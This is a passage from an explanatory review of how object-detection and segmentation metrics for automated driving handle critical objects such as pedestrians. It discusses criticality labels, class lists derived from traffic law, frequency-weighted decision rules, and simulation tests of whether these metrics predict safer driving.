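- **Possible paths:** an object is critical if it could reach the car's known path. For pedestrians, this area is roughly a circle whose radius is their speed multiplied by the time available.

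The scores in the table can't come from the first method alone. Under that method, time to collision would have flagged every critical pedestrian by definition, so its recall would be 1 instead of 0.03. The second method probably gave the new metric an advantage, because both check whether an area drawn around the pedestrian overlaps with the car's.

The same researchers also trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the labels. Its inputs include each object's class, position, size and velocity. The model reached an F1 of 0.936. Of the objects it flagged, 93% had the critical label, and it found 94% of all objects with that label. The paper's abstract gives the F1 as 0.96, which is higher than the results support.

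This score covers all road users together, so it doesn't show how well the model does on pedestrians. It is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the model's decision threshold on the test data. Most importantly, it measures how well the model reproduces rule-based labels, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong about which pedestrians are in danger.

### Deriving a class list from traffic law

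Collision danger can't explain why a car must stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, propose a way to work out which classes a system has to tell apart, using the German road traffic regulations as their example:

1. They list every duty the law places on the car and the objects involved. The duty to let pedestrians cross at a crossing, for instance, involves the pedestrian, the crossing and the carriageway.
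2. They merge objects that carry exactly the same duties and separate those that don't. A car may have to give way to other road users but not to wild animals, so it must distinguish them.
3. They split these groups further if collisions would differ in severity or likelihood. For example, they separate obstacles that could injure someone from those that would only damage the car.
4. They add everyday categories, such as tree and wall, to help annotators and detectors.

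They count 49 categories from steps 1 to 3, although the 39 legal and six safety categories in their results add up to 45. Either number is about twice the 23 classes in nuScenes, the longest detection list they found for driving. About half the legal categories are things the car can't collide with, including places such as motorways and built-up areas, which a detector can't enclose in a box.

The method also shows which mistakes are harmless. Confusing a tree with a wall breaks no rule, but most confusions between legal categories do. Mori and colleagues found only two cases in which an unsure system could safely assume the more demanding category. They also point out that the direction of a mistake matters, since mistaking a child for a dog is worse than the reverse.

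Scoring objects by danger is a more principled way to build a class list than counting which objects appear most often in the data. But Mori and colleagues applied it to only one country's law and did not test whether cars using the resulting list drive better. They also left out the different types of traffic sign and changeable states such as the colour of a traffic light, so their list would not distinguish a school bus with its lights flashing from one without.

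### Dividing each probability by the class's frequency

A developer who already knows which classes matter can make the network less likely to overlook them without retraining it. The software normally gives each pixel the class with the highest probability, which favours common classes when the network is unsure. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, instead divide each probability by the frequency of the class in the training data and pick the class k with the highest

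p(k | image) / p(k)

Suppose the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person. If road makes up 40% of the training pixels and people make up 1%, the results are

Road: 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25

Person: 0.1 / 0.01 = 10

The label changes from road to person. With only these two classes, any probability of "person" above about 2.4% would give the pixel that label.

The researchers trained a network on about 20,000 street images from Volkswagen and tested both rules on 200 others.

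| | Highest probability | Divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Average recall, people | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Average precision, people | 61.1% | 37.4% |
| Regions labelled as people (368 real) | 289 | 857 |
| mIoU, all classes | 68.8 | 63.6 |

The adjusted rule found many more people, but it also marked more than twice as many regions as there really were. Someone who judged it by mIoU alone would reject it. Many of the false alarms were small patches in unlikely places. The rule accounts for how often people appear at each position in the image, and they almost never appear near the top, so even a tiny probability is enough for it to mark a person there.

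The rule also weights each class by its rarity, so a class that appears half as often gets twice the weight, even if missing it would do no harm. A developer could choose the weights directly instead, but would then have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed pedestrian.

A filter can remove some of the false alarms. In *MetaFusion* (2019), Chan, Rottmann and colleagues examine only the regions where the adjusted rule finds a person and the usual rule doesn't. A second model uses the network's uncertainty to judge whether each region contains part of a real person. If it judges that a region doesn't, the software keeps the usual rule's label.

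The first test of the idea used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 90% of the training images for one class removed. Without the filter, the adjusted rule reduced misses in that class from 611 to 271 but increased false alarms from 39 to 432. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to accept when the object is a pedestrian in the road. Adding the filter balanced misses and false alarms better than weakening the adjustment did.

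### Whether any of these scores predict how a car drives

A better score is useful only if it leads to safer driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, say there is little evidence so far that weighting objects by relevance makes driving safer. They scored two detectors on 10 nuScenes sequences by how far a planner's path differed from the one it chose with perfect detection, so lower scores are better.

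| Detector | AP | Median path difference | Mean path difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REG | 0.45 | 22.7 | 79.0 |
| FCOS3D | 0.32 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The detector with the higher AP led to much worse paths. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's explanation is that the planner uses each object's size, direction and speed, which AP hardly measures. This result shows that AP can be badly wrong, but two detectors are too few to show that it is generally a poor guide.

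The researchers then discarded detections with low criticality, which reduced REG's median path difference from 22.7 to 9.0 but barely changed the mean for FCOS3D. They picked the criticality threshold that worked best on the same 10 sequences, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Keeping every highly critical detection, however uncertain, made REG's paths slightly worse because many of those objects did not exist, though in one scene it recovered a bus that REG would otherwise have missed. Ceccarelli and Montecchi acknowledge that even a small deviation from the ideal path can cause a collision.

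A simulation can measure safety more directly, because the car responds to what it detects. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) measured the errors that the open-source driving system Apollo made on nuScenes with different sensors. They then added similar errors to a simulated car driven by Apollo, and ran each situation 500 times per sensor setup.

When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with only a camera came within 1 m of them in 99.2% of runs. The car never came that close with lidar or with all sensors combined. The camera-only setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups, but it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the software did not predict a collision.

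The detection rate was therefore useless as a guide to safety in this test, but the researchers had used an unusually loose definition of detection, accepting a match up to 10 m from the real object. With nuScenes' limits of 0.5 to 4 m, some of the same position errors would have counted as misses, and the detection rate might have shown how poorly the camera performed.

In another situation, a slower vehicle was ahead of the car when the pedestrian stepped out. The camera-only car came within 1 m of an obstacle in 59% of those runs, less often than with the pedestrian alone, because it had already slowed down for the vehicle ahead. A score based only on detections can't predict this effect. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that no perception metric carries over easily to every driving system, because systems may differ in which errors they handle well, such as wrong labels or false alarms.

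None of these experiments tests whether cars crash less often when they use the detectors that EPSM or the braking metrics rank higher. Researchers could test this by scoring 20 detectors on the same recordings and then running each in a simulator with the same driving software. If the criticality scores predicted collisions well, and better than mAP did, researchers would have good reason to prefer the criticality metric. They would then need to repeat the test with different driving software to find out whether the result depended on how one car plans and brakes.
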